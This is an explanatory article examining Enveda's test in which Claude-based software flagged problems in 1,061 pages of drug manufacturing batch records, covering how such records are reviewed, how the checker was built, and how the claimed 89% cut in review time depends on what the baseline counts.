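# Claude and the 89% cut in review time for drug manufacturing records

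## The claim, the company and the documents

On 27 October the AI company Anthropic reported in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that its language model Claude had cut the time needed to review a set of drug manufacturing records by 89%. The 1,061 pages of records came from the production of an experimental drug for a Phase 2 trial, the first stage designed mainly to look for signs that a drug works in patients. The figure comes from a single test by the biotechnology firm Enveda, which used its own records and had four of its own staff provide the human review times.

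Drug makers keep such records because testing the finished product can't catch everything. Dissolving a tablet to measure its contents destroys it, so a laboratory tests a small sample and infers the rest. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the body of legally binding quality rules for making medicines, therefore also requires a written account of how each batch was made, with values, times and signatures. Somebody has to review that account before patients take the drug, and the claimed 89% cut is in the time this review takes.

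### How the claim widened

Enveda was one of six partners in Anthropic's post, alongside BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Generate Biomedicines and the investment firm The Column Group. Much of the post concerned molecules, but Enveda's case was about paperwork. 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report that follows the post closely, lists about 35,000 antibody designs from one partner and a gene sequence that another shortened by roughly 70%. It reports that Enveda built a system in which Claude points out possible problems in manufacturing documents and tried it on 1,061 pages. Human review time for those pages fell by 89%, from over 25 hours to under three.

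Most of those terms were missing from a headline published a day later. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*, covered the announcement for the technology site TechRadar on 2 November, and the site's headline for link previews was "Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%". Enveda timed the review of one packet of manufacturing records, but the headline refers to pharmaceutical documents in general, which include trial reports, safety reports and package leaflets. Its present tense suggests a standing ability, though the figure comes from a single result. The headline also doesn't mention Enveda's staff, although the three hours included the time they spent deciding which of the software's flags (the possible problems it marks for a person to look at) were real.

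TechRadar exaggerated another of the partnerships in the same way. In the headline on the article's page, a "Big Pharma giant" "relies on" Claude to predict whether clinical trials will succeed. 日本時事新聞 reported that the company, Bristol Myers Squibb, had only recently started asking Claude to assess a trial plan and estimate its chances of success, and that it intends to expand the work in 2027.

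None of this makes the 89% wrong, but Enveda's test supports a much narrower claim than the headline suggests. Someone who read only the headline would expect a drug company to review any of its documents in about a ninth of the usual time.

Later coverage restated the limits. Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (18 November 2026) described the timing as covering "one packet and one comparison" and left error rates and review times at other sites, and on other products and document formats, to future evaluations. But the same article also quotes a claim that goes further than Enveda's published evaluation. Dan Wee, Enveda's chief execution officer, told a conference audience in Las Vegas that the software had turned up "seven major findings" after human reviewers had overlooked them. The evaluation had described these seven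 as additional issues that Enveda's team considered relevant and resolved with the manufacturer. In drug manufacturing, "major" is often a formal grade between critical and minor, so the word carries more weight there than in ordinary speech.

### Enveda

Enveda has its headquarters in Boulder, Colorado, and a second site in Hyderabad, India. Viswa Colluru, who had worked at the AI drug discovery company Recursion, founded Enveda in 2019. The company looks for drugs among the molecules that living things make. Enveda (2024) says that nearly half of medicines in pill form derive from a natural molecule, and argues that chemists have hardly begun to search the rest of nature because identifying a single compound takes so much work.

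The work is slow because a plant extract can contain thousands of different molecules, and an experiment can show that the extract does something useful without showing which molecule is responsible. Enveda runs its samples through a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures the pattern they leave. As movetheneedle.news' *Enveda’s AI search for new medicines hidden in nature* (2026) explains, the company trained an AI model called PRISM on large amounts of this data to predict a molecule's structure from its pattern. Laboratory staff still have to confirm the prediction and find out whether the molecule affects a disease. Medicinal chemists then alter the promising molecules until they behave like drugs, so the pill that reaches a trial usually contains a modified version of a natural molecule.

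Three candidates had reached human testing by September 2026:

- ENV-294, a once-daily pill for eczema and asthma, is the furthest along and has entered Phase 2.
- ENV-308, a pill for metabolic conditions including obesity, takes its inspiration from a molecule that the body releases during hard exercise. Enveda has tested it in 88 healthy volunteers.
- ENV-6946, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease that patients take by mouth, entered Phase 1 in late 2025.

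On 23 September, about five weeks before Anthropic's post, Enveda announced a $311 million financing round. Wu (2026), in *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*, compared the round to some of the larger biotech stock market debuts that year. Enveda says the round brought the total it has raised to more than $845 million.

ENV-294 is the most likely subject of the 1,061 pages, since they come from a Phase 2 campaign and it is the candidate already in Phase 2. This is an inference, and the records could instead belong to ENV-308. A company makes its trial supply before the trial begins, and the September funding is also meant to carry ENV-308 into later-stage studies.

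The rest of the pipeline partly explains the interest in paperwork. Colluru told Wu's publication in June that Enveda was evaluating 17 programs. Each one that reaches a trial will need its own manufacturing process, batches and records. Using an AI model to find molecules faster doesn't reduce the number of records and may increase it.

### What the records consist of

A batch is the quantity of drug made in one production run. Because everything in a batch has the same production history, a company approves or rejects it as a whole, and the central document covers exactly one batch.

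That document begins as the **master record**. Before production starts, people who know the process write down the full procedure, including the ingredients and their quantities, the equipment, each instruction in order, the limits for each measurement, when to take samples, and the expected amount of product. A second person checks the master record, and then it goes for approval to the quality unit, the staff with the legal duty to review records and to approve or reject batches. After that, nobody may change the procedure without a new approval.

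For every batch, the manufacturer issues a numbered copy of the master record, which the operators fill in as they work. They enter the actual weight next to the required weight, the actual temperature next to the permitted range, the time and their initials. For important steps, a colleague watches or checks the work and also signs. The completed copy is the **executed batch record**, which people in the industry usually just call the "batch record". Much of the review consists of comparing what the operators recorded with what the master record requires.

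Many of the entries are **in-process measurements**, which operators or a nearby laboratory take during production. In chemical manufacture, these might be the temperature and acidity of a reaction mixture, or the share of starting material that has not yet reacted. For tablets, they would include weight and hardness. An operator who sees that a reaction is incomplete can let it run longer if the instructions allow. The measurements also record conditions inside the vessel that a test on the final powder may not reveal.

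**Yield calculations** compare what came out with what could have come out. The formula is simple:

yield (%) = 100 × actual mass ÷ theoretical mass

The theoretical mass is the most product that the chemistry allows from a given amount of starting material. A yield below the expected range suggests a spill, a leak or a reaction that stopped early. A yield above the range is just as suspicious. The product may still contain solvent, someone may have misread a balance, or more material may have gone in at the start than the record shows.

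When something departs from the instructions or the limits, the manufacturer writes a **deviation report** explaining what happened, why, how it could have affected the product and what the firm decided. Deviations are common and don't necessarily make a batch bad. A careful investigation may show that a brief dip in temperature was harmless, but reviewers worry about departures that have no report.

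A **certificate of analysis** is a laboratory's statement of test results for one lot of material. It lists each test, the method, the permitted limit and the result. Raw materials arrive with certificates, and the laboratory issues another for the finished batch. The reviewer has to compare documents, because the lot number on a raw material's certificate must match the one the operator wrote down when weighing the material. If they don't match, the test results are for a different lot from the one weighed.

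**Standard operating procedures** (SOPs) are instructions for jobs that recur whatever the product or batch, such as cleaning a reactor, calibrating a balance or correcting a mistake in a record. A reviewer needs them because they define what counts as a proper entry. For example, a single signature for a weighing is a fault only if the relevant SOP requires two.

The 1,061 pages included batch record material. Health Data Management describes them as manufacturing records from a Phase 2 campaign, and Wee spoke of "our batch record". Some of the content was handwritten, including a note that the software misread. Wee also named SOPs among the paperwork that the project targeted, but that doesn't establish that the timed packet contained any.

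The number of batches is less certain. A campaign is a planned series of production runs, often for a single trial, and it can yield several batches, each with its own record. Wee used the singular. The page count doesn't settle the question, because a batch record with its printouts and certificates can run from a few dozen pages to several hundred. One secondary summary says the packet held four batch records, which would average about 265 pages each. That is an ordinary length, but it doesn't confirm the number, and the summary may have confused the number of records with the number of Enveda's internal reviewers, which is also four.

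### How people review a batch record

Small drug developers often don't own a factory. The company that develops a drug and answers to the regulator for it is called the sponsor. Here the sponsor is Enveda, which pays an outside firm, called a contract manufacturer, to make the drug. Both companies therefore read the same record, one after the other.

The contract manufacturer's quality unit reviews the record first, usually after a production supervisor has checked it for blanks. A quality reviewer who took no part in making the batch reads it from beginning to end. The reviewer checks that every page is there and that the operator has completed every entry or struck it out with an explanation. The reviewer also checks that the values are within their limits, the sums are correct, and the weight on the balance printout matches the handwritten one. Questions go back to the people who made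 the entries, who may not erase anything. To correct an entry, they usually draw a single line through it so that it stays legible, write the right one beside it, and add initials, a date and a reason.

Once the manufacturer's quality unit has signed the record, the sponsor receives a copy and reviews it again. This second review partly repeats the first, but the sponsor's chemists know the molecule, whereas the manufacturer works for many clients and knows its own procedures best. The chemists may notice that a temperature well within its limits is still odd because every earlier batch ran three degrees cooler. The sponsor compiles its comments, the manufacturer answers them or amends the record, and the exchange can go through several rounds.

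The next step is to decide whether to release the batch. Commonly, the manufacturer's quality unit releases it to the sponsor, and the sponsor's quality staff then release it for use in the trial. A contract between the two firms sets out who does what. If a question remains open, the batch is held in a locked or labelled part of the warehouse. No patient can receive it until the decision is made, even though it may turn out to be good. A batch is rejected if it has a fault that nobody can explain away.

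The Enveda test covered the sponsor's part of this sequence, so the 89% cut applies to Enveda's review and not to the manufacturer's own. Enveda's reviewers read the records, and Enveda then took the extra issues to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's quality unit would normally have signed off the pages by then. If it had, every problem in the test had been missed by at least one professional reader before Enveda's people or its software saw it.

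### A page with four faults

An invented example shows what the reading involves. Suppose a contract manufacturer is making the active ingredient of a pill. Operators heat 10.0 kg of a starting material with an excess of a second chemical, cool the mixture, filter off the product, and dry and weigh it. The chemistry allows at most 12.0 kg of product from that amount of starting material. One page of the executed batch record looks like this:

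| Step | Instruction and limit | Entry | Time | Operator | Second signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weigh starting material: 9.9 to 10.1 kg | 10.0 kg | 08:10 | AR | |
| 2 | Heat to 58–62 °C; start of reaction | 60 °C | 08:55 | AR | TM |
| 3 | End of reaction, after at least 2 hours | 61 °C | 11:05 | AR | TM |
| 4 | Cool to 5 °C or below, then start filtering | 4 °C | 10:40 | AR | TM |
| 5 | Dry; water content no more than 0.5% | 0.7% | 19:30 | LK | TM |
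| 6 | Weigh both drums; yield 80–92% of 12.0 kg | 5.7 + 5.6 = 10.3 kg; 85.8% | 20:15 | LK | TM |

Step 1 lacks the signature of a second person, who should have watched the weighing. TM may have watched and forgotten to sign. Nobody can weigh the material again once it is in the reactor, so the signature would have been the only independent evidence that 10.0 kg went in. TM can honestly sign late only if TM was there, and a signature from memory is much weaker evidence.

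The record has the operator starting to filter at 10:40 in step 4, twenty-five minutes before the reaction ends in step 3, so one of the two times must be wrong. If AR meant 12:40, a dated correction with a reason is enough to fix the entry. If 10:40 is right, the reaction ran for at most an hour and three quarters, short of its two-hour minimum, and the product may contain leftover starting material that patients would swallow. AR may instead have filled in the times at the end of the shift. Entries are supposed to be made as the work is done, so a reviewer would then have reason to doubt the other times on the page.

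The water content in step 5 is too high, at 0.7% against a limit of 0.5%. Water can make some compounds break down in storage, and it dilutes the drug slightly, since part of each weighed gram is water. LK recorded the value honestly and TM signed for it, but the page doesn't mention a deviation report or a further round of drying with a new measurement. Either might be recorded on another sheet, and a reviewer, human or software, couldn't tell from this page alone. Health Data Management notes that a flagged form may have a real omission or the information may be somewhere else, and that a person has to look at the context to find out which.

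Step 6 gives the total for the two drums, which hold 5.7 and 5.6 kg, as 10.3 kg instead of 11.3 kg. This error hides a warning sign, because the wrong total gives a yield of 85.8%, comfortably within the range, while the correct total gives 94.2%, which is above it.

The warning may trace back to an error in step 1. The extra water accounts for only about 23 grams (0.2% of 11.3 kg), and the batch is some 260 grams over the top of the range. But if AR misread the balance and put in 10.5 kg of starting material, the theoretical mass would be 12.6 kg, and 11.3 kg of product would be a normal yield of 89.7%. The signature missing from step 1 is the only one that could have ruled this out. A reviewer who connects the faults will ask whether step 1 was done correctly, rather than just asking for a signature, a corrected sum and a corrected time.

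I̶t̶ ̶t̶a̶k̶e̶s̶

[Correction: the struck-through fragment above is a typing slip and should be deleted.]

That page has 24 boxes for operators to fill in. A thousand such pages would hold 24,000 entries, nearly all correct, and the reviewer has to stay alert for the few that aren't. Some pages have fewer boxes, and others are only printouts or certificates, but it still isn't surprising that careful people miss errors.

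### Why Enveda took on the paperwork

Enveda undertook the project because of the time its manufacturing chemists spent on paperwork, which 日本時事新聞 reported as up to 75% of their working hours. In Las Vegas, Wee said that manufacturing records and regulatory documents can take up time and money long after scientists have a promising candidate. Anthropic was interested because it believes that drug development has no single problem for AI to solve, since the delays are scattered along the whole process, and that the way to find them is to get involved in real drug programs.

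The 75% is a maximum, as "up to" indicates, so it describes the busiest chemists or the busiest periods, and the average could be much lower. It also covers every kind of paperwork. Besides reading finished batch records, chemists write master records, answer a manufacturer's questions, help investigate deviations and draft the manufacturing chapters of applications to regulators.

For that reason, it would be wrong to multiply the 75% by the 89%. Suppose review took up a third of the busiest chemist's paperwork, or ten hours a week (the third is an illustrative guess). An 89% cut would save about nine of those hours, which is more than a full working day. Twenty hours of other paperwork would remain, much of it writing, and Enveda also used Claude for some of that, to produce first drafts of two regulatory documents.

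## How the checker reads manufacturing records

Enveda calls the checker the CMC Document Processor. CMC stands for chemistry, manufacturing and controls, the part of drug development that covers how a company makes and tests a drug. In Las Vegas, Wee pointed the audience to a public example of the checker on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, because other drug developers have to review the same kind of documents.

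Accounts of the checker are clearest about its input, which is copies of documents, and its output, which is flags that people then judge. Any program for this job has to turn pages into text, group related entries and compare them. There are several ways to do each step, and Enveda's code may depart from the usual ones at any point.

### Why the checker works on copies

Health Data Management reports that, according to Anthropic, the checker received read-only copies of the files, which it could open but not change. Enveda's document management system remained the record of authority, so its version counts if two copies disagree. That system is validated, meaning someone has tested it and documented that it does its job, as drug manufacturing rules require.

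Giving the checker read-only copies protects evidence. On the invented page from earlier, an operator added 5.7 and 5.6 kg and got 10.3. A program with permission to edit the file could change the total to 11.3, which would correct the sum but erase the original mistake, and with it a reason to ask what else went wrong that evening. With read-only copies, the checker can still mislead the person who reads its flags, which can be serious, but it can't change the original record.

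The checker's copies sometimes go out of date. If they date from Monday and the manufacturer sends an amended page on Tuesday, the checker may flag a signature as missing when it is on the amended page. The reviewer therefore has to look up the page in the document system before writing to the manufacturer.

Keeping the flags separate from the corrections and decisions also makes it easier for a company to establish later what influence the software had, as Health Data Management points out. An auditor could compare the two lists to see which flags led to a correction. Somebody should also check how many pages a reviewer opened if the times show that the reviewer closed forty flags in ten minutes.

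Other designs put the software's output closer to the signature. SAP's *Batch Release Hub for Life Sciences custom release checks* describes a feature that analyses documents attached to a release check and proposes results on the screen used by the Qualified Person, the individual who certifies each batch in the European Union. As at Enveda, a human makes the final decision. SAP promotes the feature as sparing the Qualified Person from searching through long documents. This saves time, but showing a proposal right next to the sign-off may also make it easier to sign without checking the documents.

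### From a scanned page to text

A computer receives a scanned page as a grid of light and dark dots, without any text. The older way to extract the text is optical character recognition (OCR), which finds the lines on the page and matches each shape to a letter or digit. OCR works well on clean print but much less well on handwriting.

OCR can also lose the layout, which conveys much of the meaning in a batch record. A "60" can be a requirement or the operator's measurement, depending on its column. If an operator crossed out 10:40 and wrote 12:40 beside it, OCR may return both times with no sign that one was withdrawn.

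Claude and other recent models can process the image directly. The software cuts it into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The model processes these along with its written instructions, then produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. It relies heavily on context to read unclear handwriting. A scrawl between "temperature" and "°C" is almost certainly a number, and in a column of 60s and 61s it is probably close to 60.

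That strength is also a danger in record review, because the reviewer is looking for entries that don't fit and the model tends to read entries as if they do. It may read a sloppily written 66 in a column of 60s as 60. Such a misreading can look like a valid entry, whereas OCR errors are often recognizable as errors, such as "1O.3 kg" with a letter O.

Designers can combine the methods. Pages that began as digital files already contain their text and need no text recognition. Printed scans can go through OCR, and handwriting and complicated tables can go to the model. The program then stores every value under its production step, with its unit, time and page number, so that a recorded temperature of 60 °C stays linked to the instruction to heat the mixture to between 58 and 62 °C.

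How much damage do misreadings do? A thousand pages like the invented one would hold 24,000 entries. Suppose that 20 of those are truly outside their limits, that the software misreads one entry in 200, and that half of the misread values land outside the limits. These numbers are made up, but they show how the errors divide:

false flags ≈ 23,980 × 0.005 × 0.5 ≈ 60

real problems misread ≈ 20 × 0.005 = 0.1

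The reviewer would get about 80 flags. Misreadings would cause three quarters of them, and checking those would waste time. But misreadings would rarely hide a real problem, so the reviewer would very probably find all 20 among the flags.

That result depends on the software misreading good and bad entries equally often. This is doubtful, because the software tends to misread entries as expected values. If it turned one in ten abnormal values into normal ones, two of the 20 problems would go unflagged. An average accuracy figure for reading scans can't settle this, because nearly all the entries it covers are ordinary. Settling it would require measuring accuracy on the abnormal entries alone.

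Small misreadings can also have large effects. QbDVision's *Building Scalable AI for CMC* (2026), a post from a software vendor, gives the example of "kg" in place of "mg", a one-character error that changes the weight by a factor of a million. An error that large is easy to spot, since nobody charges a reactor with 10 mg of starting material. A lost decimal point is harder to spot, because a weight ten times too large may still look possible.

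The same post warns that a model can supply values where the source has none. In a batch record, an empty box is often what the reviewer is looking for, and a model that fills it with the expected value hides the problem. One defence is a separate check by ordinary code, which can count the dark pixels inside the box and treat it as empty if there is no ink, whatever the model returned.

Enveda's checker misread a handwritten note but marked it as needing verification, so it has some way of passing a doubtful reading to a person.

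A factory can avoid most of this trouble by having its operators type into an electronic batch record as they work. The system immediately compares each entry with its limit, and the quality unit concentrates on the entries that broke a rule, an approach called review by exception. Yamal (2026), in *Electronic Batch Record Drafting and Auto Reconciliation AI for Pharma Plants*, cites an analysis by the consultancy EY in which a successful system reduces the review of a 150-page record to roughly three pages. Yamal's article is marketing for such software, and it compares page counts rather than hours.

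Even if the figure is right, it doesn't help a company in Enveda's position much. The contract manufacturer decides whether its operators work on paper or on screens, and the sponsor reviews the records in whichever form they arrive. An electronic system also does little for a batch already recorded by hand.

### Bringing related pages together

Many problems in a batch record show up only when separate pages are compared. An operator may write down a lot number on page 40, and the certificate of analysis for that lot may be on page 900. To find a mismatch, the software has to check one page against the other.

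Comparing every page with every other isn't practical. For 1,061 pages, the number of pairs is

1,061 × 1,060 ÷ 2 = 562,330

and some contradictions involve three documents or more.

Developers usually split long files before giving them to a language model. Models process their input in tokens, which in ordinary English average somewhat less than a word each. If a scanned page took 1,500 tokens, the whole packet would come to about 1.6 million, which is a lot for one input. A model that can accept that much may still overlook a detail in the middle. It is better to split a file at natural boundaries, such as the end of a production step, because a cut at a fixed number of pages could separate a table from its heading, or a footnote from the entry it explains.

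But splitting the files can put the lot number and its certificate in different pieces. A common remedy is to go through the files twice. In the first pass, the program builds an index of facts that should agree across documents, such as lot numbers, equipment numbers, weights and times, with the page for each. In the second, it compares the entries and goes back to the original pages when they don't match. But if the program leaves the lot number on page 40 out of the index, it has nothing to compare with the certificate in the second pass.

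Health Data Management reports that Wee, speaking in Las Vegas, also stressed giving the software the relevant context instead of asking it to judge isolated pages. According to 日本時事新聞, Enveda connected all of its manufacturing documents to Claude when it built the system. More context allows more checks. For example, a page that records 0.7% water in a dried powder shows a fault when read alone, but a deviation report elsewhere may show that the manufacturer dried the powder again and got 0.3%.

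More context also gives the checker more ways to make mistakes, and old versions of procedures are the most awkward. Suppose a standard operating procedure required one signature for a weighing until June and has required two since then. A weighing in March with one signature is correct, but the checker will flag it if it uses the current procedure. If the firm had instead tightened the rule in January and the checker used the previous year's version, it would miss a real omission.

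The right version is therefore the one in force on the day of production, which is not always the newest. Ordinary code can pick that version if each procedure comes with the dates it took effect and lapsed. Without the dates, a model has to work out from the text which version applies. Using the wrong version is a hard mistake to notice because the limit and the page are real, and only the date is wrong.

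Missing pages are also a problem, because a checker can confirm that the files it received contain no deviation report, but not that the manufacturer never wrote one.

### What ordinary code can check

Once the entries exist as text, a good part of the comparison needs no AI. Four simple rules would catch the four faults on the invented page:

- if a step requires a second signature and the box is empty, raise a flag;
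- if filtering starts before the reaction ends, raise a flag;
- if the water content exceeds 0.5%, raise a flag;
- if the recorded total differs from the sum of the drums, raise a flag.

A current language model would usually add 5.7 and 5.6 correctly, but code gets it right every time and costs almost nothing to run. If the code has a bug, a programmer can find the line responsible. Yamal describes dividing the work this way, with fixed rules for signatures and times and a language model for free text.

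However, code makes errors when its rules are incomplete. A rule that compares clock times without dates will flag every step that begins at 23:50 and ends at 00:20. A rule that only checks for a signature will accept any mark in the box, including the initials of someone who was absent that day. Someone also has to turn each instruction into a rule, which is a lot of work if every product has its own master record. A language model can help by reading "after at least 2 hours" and proposing a minimum duration of 120 minutes. A person can check the proposed rule once, and code can then apply it to every batch.

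Language models become necessary where the meaning is in sentences:

| Problem to check | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum, or a value outside its limit | Code | The software misread a number |
| Times in the wrong order | Code | The run passed midnight |
| Empty field | Code | The information is on another page |
| A deviation report contradicts the batch record | Language model | The two describe different events |
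| The reason for a correction doesn't explain it | Language model | The model accepts a plausible excuse |
| Two faults may have one cause | Language model, then a chemist | The link is a coincidence |

Suppose a deviation report puts a pump failure at 14:00 "during the second wash", while the batch record has the second wash starting at 15:10. A fixed rule would catch this only if a programmer had foreseen that exact combination. A language model can match the two descriptions and point out the conflict, but it could be wrong, for example if the report's writer counted the rinse as the first wash.

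The last row of the table shows the most ambitious check. On the invented page, the corrected yield of 94.2% is too high, and the missing signature is for the weighing that would explain it. Fixed rules would flag these separately. A model might connect the two and suggest that too much starting material went in. A chemist would have to judge whether that is likely, perhaps by checking how much starting material was left in the warehouse.

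### How keyword search differs

Before language models helped people review scanned batch records, software helped with the much smaller task of finding words in them. Mondaq's *How a Pharma Business Transformed Its Batch Release with AI-Powered Document Mining* describes a tool that a consulting team set up for a drug company. The user entered words, and within seconds the tool found and highlighted every occurrence in a PDF and extracted the surrounding text. The first version was not connected to the client's laboratory or manufacturing systems. The consultants say it reduced the time for batch release "by a significant percentage" but give no number.

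A search like that gets the reviewer to the right page faster, but it doesn't judge what is on the page. Searching for "deviation" finds every deviation report, but reviewers worry most about departures that nobody reported, and an empty signature box has no word to search for. Searching for "10.3 kg" finds the wrong total on the invented page, but the reviewer has to suspect the total first, because the search doesn't show that the drums add up to 11.3 kg.

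One clear advantage of search is that every result is a passage from the document, so the tool can't make up an explanation and the reviewer can see at once whether it is relevant. But search still depends on OCR to convert images to text. If OCR turned "deviation" into "devlation", a simple search would miss the passage and the reviewer wouldn't know.

### Why two runs can produce different flags

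Unlike a search, a language model may give different results when run twice on the same record. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks among them with some randomness. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences in the servers' calculations can change which token is picked when the top candidates are almost equally likely. The checker may therefore flag a borderline problem on one run and not on another.

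The obvious response is to run the program several times and pool the flags. If a single run catches a given problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs catches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.8 and three runs, this comes to 99.2%. But the chance of a false flag grows by the same formula, so a harmless entry with a 10% chance of being flagged in one run has a 27% chance of being flagged at least once in three. In a packet with 100 such entries, a person would have to deal with about 27 false flags instead of 10.

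The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is only partly true. The random choices change from one run to the next, but smudged digits and outdated procedures are the same in every run. Repetition therefore helps with errors caused by the random choices but does little about errors caused by the input. Enveda ran its checker on the 1,061 pages more than once, which is a sensible way to find out how much the flags vary.

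### From a flag to a correction

According to Health Data Management, somebody must be able to check a useful flag against the original document, and somebody must be accountable for what happens next. For the damp powder on the invented page, a good flag might read: "Page 1, step 5. Recorded water content 0.7%; limit 0.5%. No deviation report or repeat measurement found in the files provided." This gives the reviewer the location, the recorded value and the limit. The last sentence of the flag mentions only the files provided because a report may exist elsewhere.

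The page reference needs its own check, because a model can produce a convincing quotation with the wrong page number. For digital text, code can check whether the quoted words appear on that page and hold back any flag that fails. This check is weaker for handwriting, because the transcription used for comparison may come from the same model as the quotation. A small image of the original entry beside the flag is more useful there, because the reviewer can read the handwriting without searching for the page.

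The reviewer then decides whether the flag is a real problem, a step known as adjudication. The reviewer may open page 1, see that the entry was 0.1% and the software misread it, and close the flag. Or the reviewer may find a second measurement on another page that the checker failed to connect with the first. If neither explains the value, the question goes to the contract manufacturer.

At Enveda, staff decide whether a flag is meaningful, how to resolve it, and whether the record is ready to use. The checker's output is never part of the official record. Staff make any corrections in the document system, which holds the original page.

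## How the 89% saving was measured

Enveda timed people reading the 1,061 pages of records and people judging the checker's flags on the same pages. Health Data Management reports that Enveda's four internal reviewers took almost 26 hours, and that one run of the checker took just under three hours, including adjudication.

Outside consultants also reviewed the pages. A member of the quality team then judged each finding by whether an auditor would be likely to raise it. That standard covers more than risks to patients. An auditor will usually write up a missing signature even if the weighing was done correctly, because the record no longer proves that it was. But an untidy correction that is still legible would probably not count, so reviewers get no credit for listing trivial flaws. The weakness of this method is that it relies on one person's prediction of what an auditor would do, and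 a second quality specialist might have judged some findings differently.

### From 26 hours to 89%

The rounded times give

saving = (26 − 3) ÷ 26 = 88.5%

The published 89% comes from the unrounded times, which were slightly under 26 hours for the reviewers and slightly under three for the checker's run. If those times were 25.8 and 2.85 hours, for example, the saving would be 89.0%. A saving rounds to 89% when the shorter time is between 10.5% and 11.5% of the longer one. If "almost 26 hours" means at least 25.5, the checker's run took between 2 hours 41 minutes and 2 hours 59 minutes, which fits "just under three".

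The reviewers got through about 41 pages an hour, while the checker and its adjudicators got through about 354, roughly nine times as many. The time per page fell from 88 seconds to 10.

Nobody can check a page of 24 handwritten entries in ten seconds, so the adjudicators can't have reread the packet carefully. They looked at the places the checker flagged and relied on it for the rest. The 89% saving therefore comes from replacing a full human reading with a partial one. A company that kept the full reading and ran the checker as an extra precaution would spend about 29 hours instead of 26.

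### What the two times cover

Health Data Management names only adjudication as part of the three hours, so it is unclear how any other work was counted. If some work was left out, the true saving could be smaller or larger than 89%, depending on what it was.

The accounts differ on whether the three hours include computing time. Health Data Management attributes the three hours to the run as a whole, while 日本時事新聞 describes the 89% as a cut in human review time. If the checker worked alone for one of the three hours, staff spent only two hours on the packet and their labour fell by 92%. If all three hours were human work and the computing time was extra, the labour saving is still 89%, but the results took more than three hours to arrive. Comparable software needs minutes or tens of minutes for a record of a few dozen pages, so computing could be a noticeable part of the total time for 1,061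 pages.

**Set-up** for each packet includes exporting the files, checking that none are missing and supplying the right versions of the procedures. That might take half an hour, and adding it to the three hours would lower the saving to about 87%. Building the checker is a much larger job, but a company does it once. If it took one person 480 hours, or about three months, and every packet then saved 23 hours, the company would recover the time after 21 packets. A firm that makes two batches a year might never recover it, unless it can adapt the example that Enveda has made public.

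The 26 hours appear to exclude the consultants' time, since Health Data Management attributes those hours to the four internal reviewers. If the consultants spent another ten hours, the human review took 36 and the saving rises to 92%. Whether their time belongs in the comparison depends on what they contributed. Enveda measured the checker against the 11 actionable issues from the human review. If the consultants found some of those issues, the 26 hours don't cover all the work behind the list, and the published figure understates the saving.

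**Resolving issues with the manufacturer** comes after adjudication and takes time no matter who found the problem. If it takes ten hours either way, the comparison becomes 36 hours against 13, a saving of 64%. The company still saves 23 hours, but that is a smaller share of the total. A checker that finds more real problems also creates more correspondence. It would be odd to count that extra time against the checker, since a reviewer can always save time by missing problems.

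### One reviewer or four

The choice of baseline can change the result more than any of these omissions can. "Almost 26 hours for its four reviewers" most naturally means their combined time, or about six and a half hours each, but it is unclear whether each reviewer read all 1,061 pages or only a share of them.

If *r* people read each page, one complete reading took 26 ÷ *r* hours, and the saving against one complete reading is

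saving = 1 − 3*r* ÷ 26

| How the four shared the work | Readers per page | Hours for one complete reading | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each read a quarter of the pages | 1 | 26 | 88.5% |
| Two people read each half | 2 | 13 | 77% |
| Everyone read everything | 4 | 6.5 | 54% |

The pace makes it more likely that the reviewers divided the pages than that each read all of them. If each read everything, they went through 163 pages an hour, or one every 22 seconds. That is possible for printouts and certificates but very fast for pages full of handwritten entries. People often need several hours for a record of a few dozen pages, so even 41 pages an hour, the pace if they divided the pages, is fast. Each reviewer may still have read everything if the packet contained a lot of material that can be skimmed.

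The 26 hours could also be the time each of the four reviewers took. The team would then have spent about 104 hours, and the saving against that total would be 97%. This reading is less likely, because a company would have little reason to publish the 89% figure without mentioning the higher one.

Suppose everyone did read everything. Is 54% then the honest number? Only for a company that would normally have one person read the packet, and even then the two reviews would differ in quality. If each reader has a 60% chance of noticing a given problem, one reader finds 60% of the problems on average. Four independent readers would find

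1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%

The gain would be smaller with real readers, who aren't fully independent because a faint entry is faint for all of them. But a single reviewer would still probably find less than four reviewers would. The 54% saving is relative to this shorter, worse review, while the 89% is relative to the review Enveda's team actually did. To estimate its own saving, another sponsor would need to put its usual practice in the formula. If one chemist and one quality reviewer each read every page at the 22-second pace, the baseline is 13 hours and the saving is 77%.

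The 54% figure also appears in a different comparison. If the reviewers had divided the pages and worked at the same time without a break, they would have finished in six and a half hours. The checker cut that to three hours, a 54% saving in elapsed time. The saving in paid hours would still be 89%, which matters more to a firm short of chemists.

### How false flags can use up the saving

The time for a review with the checker has a simple form:

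total time = set-up + run time + number of flags × minutes per flag

Take 20 minutes of set-up, 40 minutes of computing and 6 minutes for a person to judge each flag. These values are invented, but with 20 flags they give 180 minutes, which is the three hours of the Enveda test. Each further flag adds 6 minutes, whether it is real or false:

| Flags | Total time | Saving against 26 hours | Saving against 6.5 hours |
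|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 hours | 88.5% | 54% |
| 55 | 6.5 hours | 75% | none |
| 80 | 9 hours | 65% | 2.5 hours lost |
| 250 | 26 hours | none | 19.5 hours lost |

With 250 flags, the checker saves no time even against the longer baseline. In a packet of 1,061 pages, that is only about one flag for every four pages, and a checker that had trouble reading one operator's handwriting could easily raise that many.

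A better display can save as much time as a better model. The row with 80 flags matches the earlier example of a thousand pages, in which misread numbers caused 60 false flags and real problems caused 20. Its nine-hour total assumes that every flag takes equally long, but a person can dismiss a misreading in a minute if an image of the entry appears beside the flag. The 60 false flags then take one hour and the 20 real ones take two, so the total, including set-up and computing, falls to four hours.

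Other false flags take a long time to resolve. When the checker flags a deviation report as missing, the adjudicator may have to search several files and write to the manufacturer before learning that the report exists. Ten flags like that, at half an hour each, would take five hours, which is most of the time saved compared with a single fast reader.

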